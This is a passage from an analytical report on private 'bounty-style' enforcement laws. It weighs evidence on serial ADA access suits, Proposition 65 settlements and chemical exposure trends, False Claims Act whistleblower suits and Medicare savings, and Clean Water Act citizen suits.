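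McBain used software to compare complaints by the same plaintiff, ignoring changes to names, places and minor wording. She found an average of 11 substantive changes to the factual allegations. Each plaintiff also included about three allegations that did not appear in the plaintiff's other complaints, such as inaccessible door hardware at one particular store. She concluded that frequent filers generally adapt their claims to the barriers they meet. Their descriptions of their disabilities were identical each time, but she pointed out that a disability does not change from one store to the next.

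Three of the nine, however, made no substantial changes. A specific allegation can also be false. In 2022 the district attorneys of Los Angeles and San Francisco sued Potter Handy, alleging among other things that the firm had complained about a lack of knee space under a Chinese restaurant's outdoor tables. The restaurant had no outdoor tables. Courts dismissed the case on a point of California law that applied even if the allegations were true. The prosecutors had appealed by the time the Institute for Legal Reform wrote about the case.

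About two-thirds of the sampled cases in California and Florida settled, and McBain reported a 78% settlement rate in New York. The New York figure probably leaves out some cases, because no whole number of cases out of 15 gives 78%. Across all access suits in the three districts, including those by less frequent plaintiffs, the rate was 66% or 67%. Most settlements in the sample took between 61 and 120 days in California and New York, and no more than 60 in Florida. Of roughly 6,500 cases filed in the three districts that year, 14 went to trial, and each side won seven.

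McBain argued that businesses desperate to avoid legal costs would settle faster than the two to four months these cases took. This is her weakest point, because that is quick for a lawsuit and leaves little time to gather evidence. Her Florida cases also count against the idea that damages drive the settlements. All the sampled complaints in California and New York added state claims, which can bring damages, but only a third of those in Florida did. The Florida cases still settled as often as the California ones, and sooner. The sample is small, so this is only weak evidence, but it fits the settlement formula, in which legal fees matter much more than damages.

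Whether serial plaintiffs sue for profit depends largely on what they are paid, and McBain did not examine the settlement terms. The complaints she studied support the narrower conclusion that most of these plaintiffs alleged particular violations at particular businesses. Lawyers can make a good living from accurate claims, and bounty-style statutes rely on them to do so.

### Where Proposition 65 money goes

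The money is easier to trace under Proposition 65 because the state publishes the settlements. In 2018, private enforcers and public prosecutors reported 829 settlements worth $35.2 million. Lawyers' fees and costs made up 77.5% of that total and civil penalties 17.1%, according to the California Attorney General's *Proposition 65 Settlement Executive Summary 2018*. The remaining 5.4% was payments in lieu of penalties, which typically fund environmental or consumer work by the enforcer or another group. The state keeps three-quarters of each penalty, so it received about 13 cents of every dollar defendants paid.

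The shares varied a good deal among the largest enforcers.

| Enforcer or law firm, 2018 | Settlements | Total paid | Average | Fees and costs | Penalties | In lieu of penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Environmental Health | 56 | $7.31 million | $130,500 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Consumer Advocacy Group | 31 | $4.44 million | $143,200 | 84% | 12% | 5% |
| Environmental Research Center | 47 | $4.37 million | $93,000 | 55% | 28% | 18% |
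| Clients of the Chanler Group | 136 | $3.54 million | $26,000 | 88% | 12% | 0% |
| Clients of Brodsky & Smith | 147 | $2.90 million | $19,700 | 92% | 8% | 0% |
| Ecological Alliance | 125 | $1.69 million | $13,500 | 93% | 7% | 0% |
| All settlements | 829 | $35.17 million | $42,400 | 77.5% | 17.1% | 5.4% |

Two law firms, the Chanler Group and Brodsky & Smith, handled just over a third of the settlements but brought in less than a fifth of the money. The first three organizations in the table reached 16% of the settlements but collected 46% of the money. The enforcers with the most settlements tended to settle for small sums, with nearly all of the money going to lawyers and little to penalties.

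A high fee share can have an innocent explanation. Testing a product and preparing a case costs about the same whether the violation is large or small, and a judge may approve a low penalty for a company that fixed the problem immediately. The Attorney General warns readers not to judge settlements by these summaries alone, because they leave out the changes that defendants agreed to make. The fee share has been high for years, at 73% in the Attorney General's 2013 summary, when there were 352 settlements, and 76% in the 2017 summary, when there were 688.

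The sums have since grown. CalChamber, the state's main business lobby, uses the Attorney General's data to report more than 890 settlements totaling $26.8 million in 2022 and more than 1,300 totaling $101.5 million in 2024. The average rose from about $30,000 to about $78,000, though a few very large settlements could account for much of the increase. CalChamber does not report how much went to lawyers, and the California Attorney General's *Proposition 65 Settlements by Year* lists no annual summary after 2019.

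One fee dispute suggests what lawyers charge for routine cases. In *Epps v. Walmart*, a 2024 case about lead, the plaintiff's lawyers asked for $200,000. The Attorney General objected that nobody had litigated the case, that the lawyers had used template documents, and that less than four months had passed between the notice and the settlement. He calculated that they had sent well over 300 similar notices about lead since 2020 and had collected at least $7.08 million in fees and costs from the cases they settled. The judge refused to approve the settlement, according to Roybal and colleagues.

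Judges sometimes approve settlements that the Attorney General opposes. An Assembly analysis of AB 2577, the 2026 bill on settlement approval, describes four earlier settlements that he opposed, two of them over fees. Courts approved three. In one, the judge had first written that the fees "appear to be excessive." In another, about benzene from propane tanks, the Attorney General argued that the promised warnings would never reach consumers. The analysis does not give figures on how often he objects or succeeds, but these cases show that a judge's approval is an imperfect safeguard.

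### What defendants agree to, and who checks

In California's access cases, as in McBain's sample, the risk of owing two sets of legal fees encourages early settlement. Defendants seldom use the procedures that the legislature created to help them. Lawyers reported 3,611 resolved cases to the California Commission on Disability Access in 2025. Defendants requested an early evaluation conference in 21 of them and an inspection by a certified access specialist in 28.

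Plaintiffs received damages or a monetary settlement in 96% of the resolved cases, although lawyers classified only 52% as settlements and 33% as dismissals. Only 157 cases brought no money, so even if all of them were dismissals, at least 1,021 of the 1,178 cases classified as dismissals produced a payment. Researchers who rely on dockets should therefore not assume that a dismissal was a win for the defendant, because often the defendant paid and the plaintiff dropped the case.

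Changes to the building were less common than payments. Lawyers reported injunctive relief in 42% of cases and "another favorable result" in 20%, so at least 37% of cases had neither. After subtracting the few cases without a payment, at least a third of all cases ended with money and no other reported benefit. Some of those businesses may have made repairs before the case ended, leaving no need for an injunction. The lawyers write these reports themselves, so the results depend on how they interpret the questions.

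Under Proposition 65, a defendant typically agrees to add a warning or change the product. However, some settlements have led to neither a warning nor lower exposure, according to the Assembly analysis. Settlements can also be very small. In 2024 one enforcer sent 143 notices to restaurants in Santa Monica that had not posted warnings about alcohol, and by early 2025 five of the restaurants had settled for $500 each. Hardly any restaurant would pay a lawyer to find out whether a claim was sound when it could settle for $500.

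No public record shows how often anyone returns to check whether a defendant has kept its promise. California's commission publishes no figures on later inspections. One Florida plaintiff in McBain's sample said in his complaint that he goes back to the premises to verify compliance, but a stated intention is weak evidence of what happens afterward. The plaintiff's lawyer has little financial reason to pay for a second visit after collecting the fee. Another lawyer might have a reason to check, because a new violation could justify a new suit.

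### Defendants who are sued again

UsableNet reported that 1,427 of the digital accessibility suits in 2025 were against companies that had faced one before. It described these as 45% of federal filings, which is correct if all 1,427 were among the 3,195 federal cases. If some were in state courts, the share should be calculated from all 5,114 suits, which gives 28%. That is closer to the 30% in UsableNet's *ADA Accessibility Lawsuit Tracker* (2026), which found 135 previously sued defendants among 444 suits in March 2026.

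UsableNet argues that companies face more suits because they make partial repairs and because law firms watch earlier defendants. It sells the thorough repairs it recommends, so it has an interest in this explanation. There are other possible explanations. A retailer may own several websites, and a settlement with one plaintiff does not normally prevent someone else from suing. A large company is also more likely to be sued than a small one, regardless of what it does about its site.

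Comparing companies that repaired their sites after the first suit with companies that did not would help show whether suits give companies a reason to comply, but UsableNet's numbers do not separate the two groups. They also show only how many of this year's defendants had been sued before, not what fraction of sued companies face another claim.

Physical access suits are harder to track because one brand can have thousands of locations. Chevron was the most frequent defendant in California's 2025 records, with 36 filings, followed by Starbucks and ARCO with 29 each. Multiple filings against a brand do not necessarily mean repeat violations, because its stations or cafés are separate premises, many of them under different owners. The 11 most frequent defendants made up only about 5% of filings. Many of the others were presumably small businesses with no legal department.

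### Whether repeat filers bring better cases

The best evidence on the quality of serial suits comes from the False Claims Act, which lets private people, called relators, bring "qui tam" suits on the government's behalf. In *Harnessing the Private Attorney General*, Engstrom (2012) assembled data on more than 4,000 of these suits filed between 1986 and 2011 to test two common criticisms, that professional plaintiffs dominate the system inefficiently and that a specialized group of lawyers is to blame for its excesses.

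Engstrom mostly rejected both. Law firms that specialized in representing relators won more often than less experienced firms and exposed larger frauds. Repeat relators won less often than first-time relators but recovered substantially more when they won. In Stanford Law School's *David Freeman Engstrom on Qui Tam*, he said he was surprised that professional relators accounted for nearly a fifth of all filings. Many are outside investigators who, unlike an employee who saw the fraud, may work partly from information the government already has. Even so, repeat relators appeared more effective at returning money to the government.

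The law firms' results may reflect the cases they attract as much as their skill, since a firm with a good reputation can choose the strongest cases from many whistleblowers. This matters less for enforcement policy than for ranking lawyers, because weeding out bad cases is itself useful. *Empirics on qui tam relators as private AGs* (Tushnet, 2012) notes from the same study that business competitors often succeeded in qui tam cases but won small sums. Engstrom suspected that some of them were using the suits as part of a wider business dispute.

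Applying these findings to disability access or product warning cases is risky, because qui tam cases get much more scrutiny through the government's investigation. HSF Kramer's *Digging Into FCA Stats Part 2* (2021) reports that 76% of the qui tam cases that ended in 2010 brought no payment from the defendant. That share had fallen to 61% by the first half of fiscal year 2020. In California's access cases last year, it was 4%. HSF Kramer is a law firm that reports from the defendant's side, but the difference is too large for that perspective to explain.

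The reason is probably the size of the stakes. A company accused of defrauding Medicare of $10 million has good reason to spend heavily on its defense, and a weak claim often fails. A restaurant facing a $4,000 claim is better off paying, whether the claim is weak or strong. Engstrom could use success rates and recoveries as rough measures of quality because those outcomes depended on the merits. When 96% of cases bring a payment, a payment is very weak evidence that a claim was true.

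The qui tam cases that the government joins also seem to be the more valuable ones. Over about a decade, the cases it declined to take over were the majority but produced only 7% of the money, according to HSF Kramer's *Digging Into FCA Stats Part 3* (2021). Part of the gap may come from the government's help rather than its choice of cases, since a relator with the Justice Department's lawyers and investigators is more likely to win. In a second study, Engstrom (2013) found substantial evidence that the department's choices depend not only on merit but also on its shortage of resources and the identity and power of the defendant. An agency that screened private claims under another statute would face similar pressures.

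Together, the studies undermine the assumption that repeat filing is itself a sign of abuse. Enforcers got better with experience where someone checked their claims and weak claims earned nothing. No comparable study covers settings where nearly every claim earns a settlement, and experience there may only help lawyers work faster.

### Claims and compliance outside the docket

Many disputes end before anyone files a suit. Launey and Vu still see a significant number of demand letters about websites, which their count excludes. California's commission received 645 letters and 3,710 complaints in 2025. Letters about physical access may be more common in states without California's ban on early demands for money. A model that used only court filings would understate a business's chance of facing a claim by an unknown amount.

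Even mandatory reporting appears to miss many federal suits. The commission received only 419 federal complaints in all of 2025, while Seyfarth counted 2,426 federal access suits in California in the first half of 2026 alone. A real increase of that size is implausible, because the national total for the first half of the year rose by only 431. The state's figures on concentration and outcomes therefore probably describe mainly cases in state court.

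Proposition 65 notices are public, which avoids the first of these problems but creates another. In 2024 there were about four notices for every settlement, but one settlement can resolve several notices and some cases take years, so the ratio does not mean that enforcers dropped three-quarters of their claims.

Access settlement amounts are usually private. California's commission records whether the defendant paid but not how much, and McBain's dockets showed only when and how each case ended. The $17,400 settlement in the earlier worked example therefore cannot be checked against a typical real one. Only Proposition 65 has a large enough public record of payments to analyze, but it covers a different kind of violation with different penalties.

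Court and settlement records contain the least evidence of compliance. The record of one restaurant's settlement is the same whether its neighbors repaved their parking lots in response or did nothing.

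## Measurements of whether the regulated conduct changed

Researchers would have to inspect parking lots to find out whether the restaurant's neighbors repaved, then estimate how many would have done so even if nobody had sued. The estimate is harder because businesses change what they do for many reasons. A convincing study therefore needs a comparison group of similar businesses that the suits could not have influenced. Researchers have looked for such groups in studies of websites, toxic chemicals and Medicare billing. For water pollution, they have measured how private suits change the work of public agencies.

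### Websites before and after a suit

Old websites are easy to inspect because internet archives keep copies. In 2010, researchers used these copies to study five organizations that had been sued over inaccessible sites: the internet company AOL, Southwest Airlines, the travel site Priceline, the accessories chain Claire's, and MARTA, Atlanta's transit authority. They gathered up to two copies of each site per year for the years around the suit and scored the home page and the pages one level below it with a standard measure of accessibility barriers.

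The researchers compared each site with a random group of websites and with the site of one similar-sized company in the same industry that nobody had sued. They found evidence that the suits had worked in the cases of MARTA, Southwest and Priceline, and weaker evidence for AOL and Claire's.

Five cases chosen for convenience cannot support a strong conclusion. A company may redesign its site around the time of a suit for unrelated reasons, and with only one matched competitor per case, a redesign by that competitor could change the result. MARTA is also a public agency, which Title III of the ADA does not cover. The study predates the current volume of filings, so it is a poor guide to how a small shop responds to a complaint that a law firm has also sent to hundreds of others. No newer study appears to have tested whether suits cause companies to make their websites more accessible.

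The web as a whole has hardly improved. Every year WebAIM (2025), an organization that promotes web accessibility, runs an automated checker on the home pages of a million leading websites. In 2019, the checker found at least one failure to meet the main accessibility guidelines on 97.8% of pages. According to yearly rates that Ott compiled on a personal website, the share fell each year from 98.1% in 2020 to 95.9% in 2024. It fell again to 94.8% in 2025 but returned to 95.9% in 2026, a figure that the trade publication Retail Focus also reports. The average number of errors per page fell from 56.8 in 2024 to 51 in 2025, then rose to 56.1 in 2026, according to WebAIM's comment on the latest results.

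Federal website suits rose by 27% between 2024 and 2025, just before this setback. But the survey is not a good test of whether the suits work. Even if each of the roughly 5,000 suits that UsableNet counted in 2025 had led to a flawless home page on a different site in the sample, the failure rate would have dropped by only about half a percentage point. It would have dropped further only if companies that had not been sued also repaired their sites as a precaution. The sample is also worldwide, and only about half of the pages identify their language as English, so American law cannot reach many of the owners.

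The failure rate also doesn't show partial improvement, since a site that goes from sixty errors to one still fails. In 2025 about 23% of pages had five errors or fewer, and WebAIM found that good pages had been getting better while bad ones got worse. The number of elements on home pages had also grown by 61% in six years. A company can fix every error named in a complaint and add new ones in its next redesign.

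Even with these allowances, the survey is evidence that fear of suits has not brought most companies into full compliance. Shopping sites averaged 71.2 errors per page in 2025, the most of any category, and 71 in 2026, even though retailers serve the public and are obvious targets for ADA suits.

### Chemicals in blood and urine

Proposition 65 offers a more direct measurement, because a federal health survey tests people's blood and urine for some of the chemicals on California's list. The survey examines about 5,000 people a year. *Trends in NHANES Biomonitored Exposures in California and the United States* (Knox, Schwarzman and colleagues, 2024) used it to follow 37 chemicals between 1999 and 2016. California had listed 11 of them before 1999, listed another 11 during the study period and listed 4 afterward. The remaining 11 were unlisted but closely related to listed ones.

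For the 11 chemicals that California listed during the period, the researchers could compare levels before and after. They obtained restricted data showing which participants lived in California and then used a method called difference-in-differences. It estimates the effect as

(change among Californians) − (change among everyone else).

The subtraction removes the effect of anything unrelated to the law that lowers exposure equally everywhere, such as a nationwide health scare. The calculation also adjusted for age, sex, income and ethnicity and, where relevant, for smoking and urine dilution.

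In 2013, California listed bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used in some plastic bottles, food can linings and receipt paper. After the listing, BPA levels were about a third lower than before among Californians and about 40% lower among other Americans, a difference small enough to be chance. For each of the other ten chemicals, the change in average levels among Californians also did not differ significantly from the change elsewhere.

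Proposition 65 could have had an effect even though the comparison found none, because the method works only if the law leaves the comparison group unaffected, and this law does not. A manufacturer that removes a chemical to avoid suits in California usually changes the product for the whole country, as companies have also told researchers in interviews, so people in Ohio benefit too. If Proposition 65 caused all of a 40% nationwide decline, Californians and Ohioans would both show a 40% drop, and the estimated effect would be zero. The numbers would be the same if a national consumer campaign had caused the whole decline. The comparison can detect only effects that stop at the state line, such as those of warning labels on products sold in California or of local news coverage.

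The researchers therefore had to rely on national trends, which are much weaker evidence. Levels fell for 8 of the 11 chemicals that California had listed before the testing began and 6 of the 11 it listed during the testing period, or 64% of the listed chemicals overall. They also fell for 11 of the 15 chemicals (73%) that were not listed during the period, so levels could fall without a listing, and a listing did not guarantee that they would.

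One reason is that the government chooses chemicals for testing because they already worry health experts, and the same worry leads regulators, retailers and shoppers to act. Levels of PFOS, one of the long-lasting fluorinated chemicals called PFAS, fell by 77% before California listed it in 2017. Knox and colleagues suggested that the decline came from personal injury suits, state laws and an industry phaseout negotiated by the federal environmental agency. Californians had lower levels of 18 of the 37 chemicals than other Americans did, but for several of them, including BPA, the gap existed before California listed the chemical.

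### One chemical for another

The best sign that Proposition 65 changed products is an apparent and unwelcome switch from BPA to bisphenol S (BPS), a close chemical relative that was not on the law's list. Between the 2013–14 and 2015–16 rounds of testing, the median level of BPA fell by 15% while the median level of BPS rose by 20%. A general move away from this kind of chemical should have reduced both. The pattern makes more sense if manufacturers were replacing BPA because it had become a legal risk and BPS had not.

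Two rounds of testing are weak evidence of a trend, but phthalates, a family of chemicals found mainly in plastics, show the same pattern over a longer period. After California listed DnBP in 2005, its levels declined, while levels of DiBP, a related phthalate that was not listed, rose by 240% between 2001–02 and 2015–16. Levels of DEHP fell after California listed it in 2003, while levels of its substitute, DiNP, rose. California then listed DiNP in 2013, and its median level dropped by 65% between the next two rounds of testing.

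The DiNP sequence is the most persuasive evidence in the study, because levels of the substitute rose and then fell in line with the dates of the two listings. It is hard to think of another cause that would produce both changes at those times. The sequence is not proof, since federal and state laws also restricted phthalates during these years and advocacy groups were campaigning against the whole family. A simple before-and-after comparison of averages is misleading for DiNP. It makes the level appear to have risen after the listing, because the median was still climbing for most of the earlier period and the lower early readings pull down that period's average.

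Substitution is a form of defensive compliance if the new chemical is as harmful as the old one. A company that replaces BPA with BPS no longer has to warn about BPA or face suits over it, but its customers may be no safer. *People's exposure to toxic chemicals declined in the U.S* (2024), from Knox's employer, the research group Silent Spring Institute, calls the substitutes "problematic" and describes their health effects as similar. The state can list the substitute later, as it did with DiNP, but that listing came ten years after the original chemical's.

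Even a perfect measurement of what happened after a listing would not isolate the effect of private suits, because a listing also brings publicity and a duty to warn that public prosecutors can enforce. Knox and colleagues came closest to separating these influences with DEHP. They noted that plaintiffs brought many well-publicized cases over it and companies settled by agreeing to remove it from their products. But they had no comparable chemical that California listed and nobody sued over.

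Measurements of the products themselves give more direct evidence of the suits' effect. In a study of two of its own enforcement campaigns, the Center for Environmental Health found that the share of imitation leather purses made with lead pigments fell from 34% to 8% over seven years, according to Chemical Watch's *NGO study* (2019). Online sales suggested that the decline was nationwide. A fall of that size in a product that plaintiffs had targeted is encouraging, but the center is one of the largest Proposition 65 enforcers, and it reported no comparison with similar products it had not targeted.

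Knox and colleagues also had a financial connection to the suits. Their funding included payments that private plaintiffs in Proposition 65 cases had directed to Silent Spring Institute instead of civil penalties, along with a state research grant and donations. One of the researchers, Polsky, had been on the Attorney General's enforcement team. The paper does not look slanted, since they plainly report the lack of a California effect and the rise of the substitutes. In its announcement, the institute went further and said that the law works. The data support the weaker claim that Proposition 65 probably helped push a few chemicals out of products across the country, some of which were replaced by closely related ones. Nobody can yet say how much of the wider decline the law caused.

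### Medicare spending after whistleblower suits

Fraud against Medicare is easier to study because the government keeps a record of every bill it pays, whether or not anyone sues the hospital that sent it. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud*, Leder-Luis (2023) matched these records to successful whistleblower suits under the False Claims Act. He grouped suits with similar allegations and studied the four groups with settlements above $100 million that he could trace in Medicare data from 1999 to 2016. The four groups involved hundreds of hospitals and other defendants, who paid $1.9 billion in total.

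Leder-Luis then estimated what Medicare would have spent if nobody had sued. Spending on a fraudulent practice often rises unusually fast, so few other kinds of spending resemble it at the same time. He therefore looked for kinds that had grown similarly at any time, shifted each one forward or backward until its growth lined up with that of the suspect spending, and combined them, giving the most weight to those that matched it most closely before the suit. He treated the difference between this combined estimate and actual spending over the next five years as the effect of the suit, giving less weight to later savings. For one group of cases, about unnecessary hospital admissions, he instead compared the defendants with hospitals in states where no hospital had faced such a suit.

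| Practice | Settlements | Estimated net saving over five years | Saving per dollar of settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals inflating their charges to collect extra "outlier" payments for costly patients | $923 million | $17.46 billion | $18.92 |
| Promotion of Botox for headaches and other unapproved uses | $600 million | −$42 million | −$0.07 |
| Overnight hospital stays for a spine procedure that patients could have as outpatients | $214 million | $281 million | $1.31 |
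| Unnecessary hospital admissions | $172 million | $1.22 billion | $7.09 |
| All four | $1.91 billion | $18.9 billion | $9.91 |

Outlier payments account for 92% of the total. Medicare was spending about $500 million a month on them when whistleblowers sued Tenet Healthcare, a large hospital company, in November 2002. Payments then fell by more than half. They fell at hospitals generally, not just at Tenet, which suggests that other hospitals had been doing the same thing and stopped.

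The estimate of $17.46 billion assumes that payments would otherwise have kept rising in roughly a straight line for five more years. Under Leder-Luis's more cautious assumption that all the suspect spending would have stayed level, the total for the four groups falls to $5.56 billion, still nearly three times the settlements. Removing changes common to all types of spending in a given month raised the total to $27.6 billion. The true saving is probably large, but the figure depends heavily on how long unchecked fraud would have kept growing.

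A change in Medicare's rules may be a bigger problem. Leder-Luis described the formula that hospitals exploited as the one in use before 2004, so Medicare evidently revised it not long after the Tenet suit. A stricter formula would reduce payments even to a hospital with no fear of whistleblowers. The suit may have hastened the revision by drawing attention to the loophole, in which case the whistleblowers deserve some credit for the saving. But the saving would then be evidence that a suit can alert a regulator, not that hospitals changed because they feared the next suit.

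A regulator can also cancel a suit's effect, as happened with Botox. About two months after the manufacturer settled, the Food and Drug Administration approved Botox for migraines. Medicare spending on the injections was ultimately slightly higher than the comparison predicted.

The three groups other than outlier payments saved about $1.46 billion, against $987 million in settlements. The admissions cases are the most convincing of these. To check whether the results could be due to chance, Leder-Luis ran the same calculation on random groups of hospitals that nobody had sued. Each of the five largest of the seven defendants had a bigger drop in inpatient spending than at least 93 of 100 such groups. The evidence on the spine procedure is weaker, because the drop in spending on overnight stays was larger than in 26 of 30 such tests. Almost half of that drop reappeared as outpatient spending,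 as expected when hospitals move a procedure to the cheaper setting. Leder-Luis found no evidence that the move harmed patients.

These were among the biggest successful suits, and account for about 7% of all the money whistleblowers have recovered in health care. Most suits are much smaller or fail, and 64% of the health care suits in his data recovered nothing. He did not estimate how much fraud there would be without the law. His results fit research he cited, which found that hospitals under investigation perform fewer angioplasties, a procedure to open blocked arteries, and that hospitals prosecuted under the law are less likely to overbill.

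The cost to the public was small by comparison. Leder-Luis estimated that federal agencies and courts spent at most $108.5 million on whistleblower suits about health care in 2018. He also pointed out a flaw in the reward, which is a share of what the defendant owes for past fraud and includes nothing for the future spending that the suit prevents. Someone who catches a fraud in its first month therefore earns very little, even if the fraud would have gone on for decades. This is an example of the gap that Shavell described between a plaintiff's motive and the public's.

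### Water pollution and public enforcement

Private suits can also change how much enforcement public agencies do. Federal environmental laws let private people and groups bring citizen suits and recover lawyers' fees if they win. If an agency responds by leaving polluters to these plaintiffs, the suits may add little to overall enforcement.

Counting suits and government actions cannot show what effect the private suits had, because agencies and private groups both pursue the worst polluters. Comparing states can also mislead. *Environmental Citizen Suits and the Inequities of Races to the Top* (Adelman and Reilly-Diakun, 2021) found that plaintiffs file most environmental citizen suits in a few states where the public supports strict rules and the state already enforces them. A comparison would therefore show more private suits where enforcement was strong, even if the suits had contributed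 nothing to it.

Langpap and Shimshack's (2010) study of the Clean Water Act, *Private citizen suits and public enforcement*, tried to address this problem by looking for influences on private suits that came from the courts rather than from polluters or the agency. If plaintiffs sue more often for such a reason, any later change in the agency's behavior is more likely to be a response to the suits. The study found that private suits led agencies to monitor polluters more but impose significantly fewer sanctions. The method's main weakness is that courts also handle government cases. If judges friendly to private plaintiffs also affect how agencies punish polluters, the method would wrongly attribute that effect to the suits.

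An earlier theoretical model, in *Pollution abatement with limited enforcement power and citizen suits* (Langpap, 2007), suggests why an agency might enforce less when citizens can sue. In the model, a regulator with limited enforcement power uses all of it when citizen suits threaten only a small penalty, and relies more on the suits as that penalty grows. This could be a sensible way to stretch a small budget, but it could also weaken deterrence, since *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement* (Gray and Shimshack, 2011), a review of the evidence, concluded that public monitoring and enforcement substantially reduce both violations and pollution. Langpap and Shimshack measured what agencies did and not discharges, so their result does not show whether the water got cleaner.

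The small number of citizen suits limits how much difference they could make in either direction. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun counted 170 Clean Water Act suits against companies and other private defendants from 2001 to 2016, compared with about 10,500 state and federal enforcement actions. If each private suit had replaced one government action, the number of government actions would have fallen by less than 2%. About 19,000 facilities hold permits to discharge pollutants under the law, so the average facility's chance of facing a citizen suit in a given year was less than one in 1,700. A company could reasonably ignore a risk that small unless it was an unusually visible polluter.

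### What goes with measurable improvement

The False Claims Act has the strongest evidence of changed behavior, partly because Medicare's records make changes visible. No agency keeps similar records of parking lots, and researchers who study websites have to reconstruct the past from archived pages. The evidence on disability access is therefore thin at least as much because little has been measured as because little has changed. The website survey is an exception, since it measures conduct on a large scale and finds very little progress.

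The money at stake probably matters too. Half of the successful whistleblower suits about health care recovered more than $1.5 million, while the average Proposition 65 settlement in 2018 was $42,400. A hospital company that expects to repay years of false bills, possibly three times over, has reason to change how it bills. It also risks exclusion from Medicare if it breaks the terms of its settlement. Some defendants sign compliance agreements overseen by a federal office, whereas a restaurant that settles an access claim has no such oversight. Since most whistleblower suits recover nothing, a hospital that bills honestly can expect to pay less than one that cheats.

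Proposition 65 lacks most of these advantages, yet it probably changed some products. The likely reason is that when a manufacturer changes an ingredient, the change affects every customer in the country and does not need constant upkeep, so one successful claim can do a lot of good. Website accessibility depends on many thousands of separate owners, and a site can become inaccessible again whenever someone adds a picture without a description.

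The wording of a rule affects what kind of improvement a lawsuit can produce. The False Claims Act covers false bills of every kind, so a hospital that replaces one false billing code with another is still breaking the law. Proposition 65 applies only to chemicals the state has listed, so a manufacturer can comply by switching to a related chemical that isn't listed yet.

These comparisons cover only a few laws, and the False Claims Act combines large stakes, inside information, government screening and good records. No study has varied one of these features while holding the others fixed, so the evidence does not show which one a new law would most need to copy.

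## How companies respond to the threat of suit

A manufacturer can avoid a Proposition 65 suit by taking the listed chemical out of its product, but it is often cheaper to print a warning on everything it sells, make a token change that satisfies the plaintiff, or stop selling in California. Companies that face other bounty-style statutes have similar choices, most of which do little for the people the rule is meant to protect.

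### Redesign

The most direct evidence of redesign comes from interviews with 32 business leaders at large manufacturers and retailers, conducted for *How a Right-to-Know Law Shifts Industry Away from Chemicals of Concern* (Ohayon, Polsky and Schwarzman, 2025). Of the leaders interviewed, 78% said Proposition 65 had prompted businesses to reformulate products, according to Silent Spring Institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law* (2025). Among the manufacturers, 63% said the law also drove changes to products sold outside California, and 81% said they consult the state's list to decide which chemicals to avoid. Food Packaging Forum's *California's Proposition 65 influences industry decision-making, research shows* reports that several interviewees had dropped suppliers that would not change their formulas.

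With so few interviews, one different answer would move the 78% figure by three percentage points. The choice of companies matters more, because the sample consisted of top-earning brands and leading "green" cleaning brands, according to Scientific American's *California Told Companies to Label Toxic Chemicals. Instead They're Quietly Dropping Them*. A top-earning brand can afford chemists, and a green brand would want to avoid carcinogens anyway, so the interviews are a poor guide to what a small importer does.

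Executives also have reason to describe their companies as careful, although anonymity should reduce the temptation. Even an honest executive may not know what the company would have done without the law, because retailers and other regulators were pressing for some of the same changes. The researchers were also sympathetic to the law. Polsky and Schwarzman described their earlier article, *The Hidden Success of a Conspicuous Law* (2020), as intentionally "lopsided" because it covered the law's benefits and not its drawbacks.

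Still, the interviews help explain why chemical levels fell in people outside California as well as in Californians. Specific examples also support the interviews. According to *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent, timely*, the state credits Proposition 65 with removing trichloroethylene, a solvent linked to cancer, from most correction fluids and toluene from most nail polishes. Polsky and Schwarzman argued that the law also works indirectly, by prompting legislatures to restrict a chemical outright. Their examples include metals in jewelry and the lead weights used to balance car wheels.

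Fear of suits cannot fully explain these redesigns, because a proper warning also protects a company from suits and usually costs less. Ohayon said that companies' reluctance to put a cancer label on a product was "the biggest driving force behind their decisions to reformulate." In the earlier example, a firm chose a $50 warning over a $1,000 repair because the warning gave the same protection for less money. If the warning also drove away $2,000 worth of business, the repair would be cheaper. The threat of suit gives the company a reason to either warn or redesign, and its dislike of the label gives it a reason to redesign. A bounty-style statute should produce fewer redesigns than Proposition 65 has if it lacks an unpopular label or some other penalty that customers impose.

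Fear of suits seems to affect how far companies go in reducing listed chemicals. Food Packaging Forum reports that 41% of interviewees eliminated a listed chemical instead of reducing it to the safe-harbor level. One reason was that the state sets these levels as amounts of daily exposure, and companies were unsure what concentration in a product would protect them from a suit.

Redesign is also more attractive when a warning is hard to give. California has now listed BPS, the chemical that apparently replaced BPA in some products, and enforcers have turned to its use in receipt paper. It accounted for nearly a fifth of the more than 5,000 notices enforcers sent in 2025 (Wagner, Lizano and Fortelka 2026, *2025 California Proposition 65 Trends*). The Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment, the state agency that maintains the list, advised that a warning printed on the receipt would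 not qualify for the safe harbor, because the customer must see the warning before touching the paper. The agency suggested alternatives, including signs at the cash register, electronic receipts and paper made without this type of chemical (Garabetian, Roy and Parker 2026, *Your Proposition 65 2025 "Wrapped"*).

### Blanket warnings

Many companies give Proposition 65 warnings without finding out whether they need to. The law exempts exposures that pose no significant risk, which for cancer means no more than one extra case per 100,000 people exposed over a lifetime. But the business has to prove that it qualifies. A private plaintiff only has to credibly allege that the product contains some amount of a listed chemical, as the judge noted in *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* (E.D. Cal. 2025).

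Proving that an exposure is low can take a lot of work. When enforcers accused makers of fishing lures of exposing anglers to phthalates, the industry hired a toxicologist. He estimated how many days a year people fish, how often they touch a lure and how much of the chemical reaches their mouths. The Los Angeles Times article *You see the warnings everywhere. But does Prop. 65 really protect you?* (2020) describes the resulting $90,000 settlement, which set how much phthalate seven companies could use without a warning.

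In the earlier model, mistaken claims cost a law-abiding firm an average of $348 a year, so a $50 warning that removes this risk is good value even though the law does not require it. Tea Haven, an online seller, told the Los Angeles Times that it could not test every product for every listed chemical, so it put a warning on every order it shipped to California. Vermont Soap added one because of a compound in its plant oils that had caused tumors in rats. One customer then returned $7,000 worth of goods, but the founder still preferred the warning to a fight with California.

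Companies have difficulty redesigning products to avoid acrylamide, which forms when people fry, roast or bake starchy foods. The state's threshold is 0.2 micrograms a day, about the amount in one small French fry, according to Fortin, in *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta*. Many sellers therefore put warnings on every product that contained it. The state has claimed that the law prompted businesses to reduce acrylamide in food. Steptoe, a law firm, criticizes the state's account in *The New Prop 65 Fact Sheet That Misses Some Facts*. It accepts that the claim may be true in some cases but argues that many businesses cannot meet the threshold and post warnings instead.

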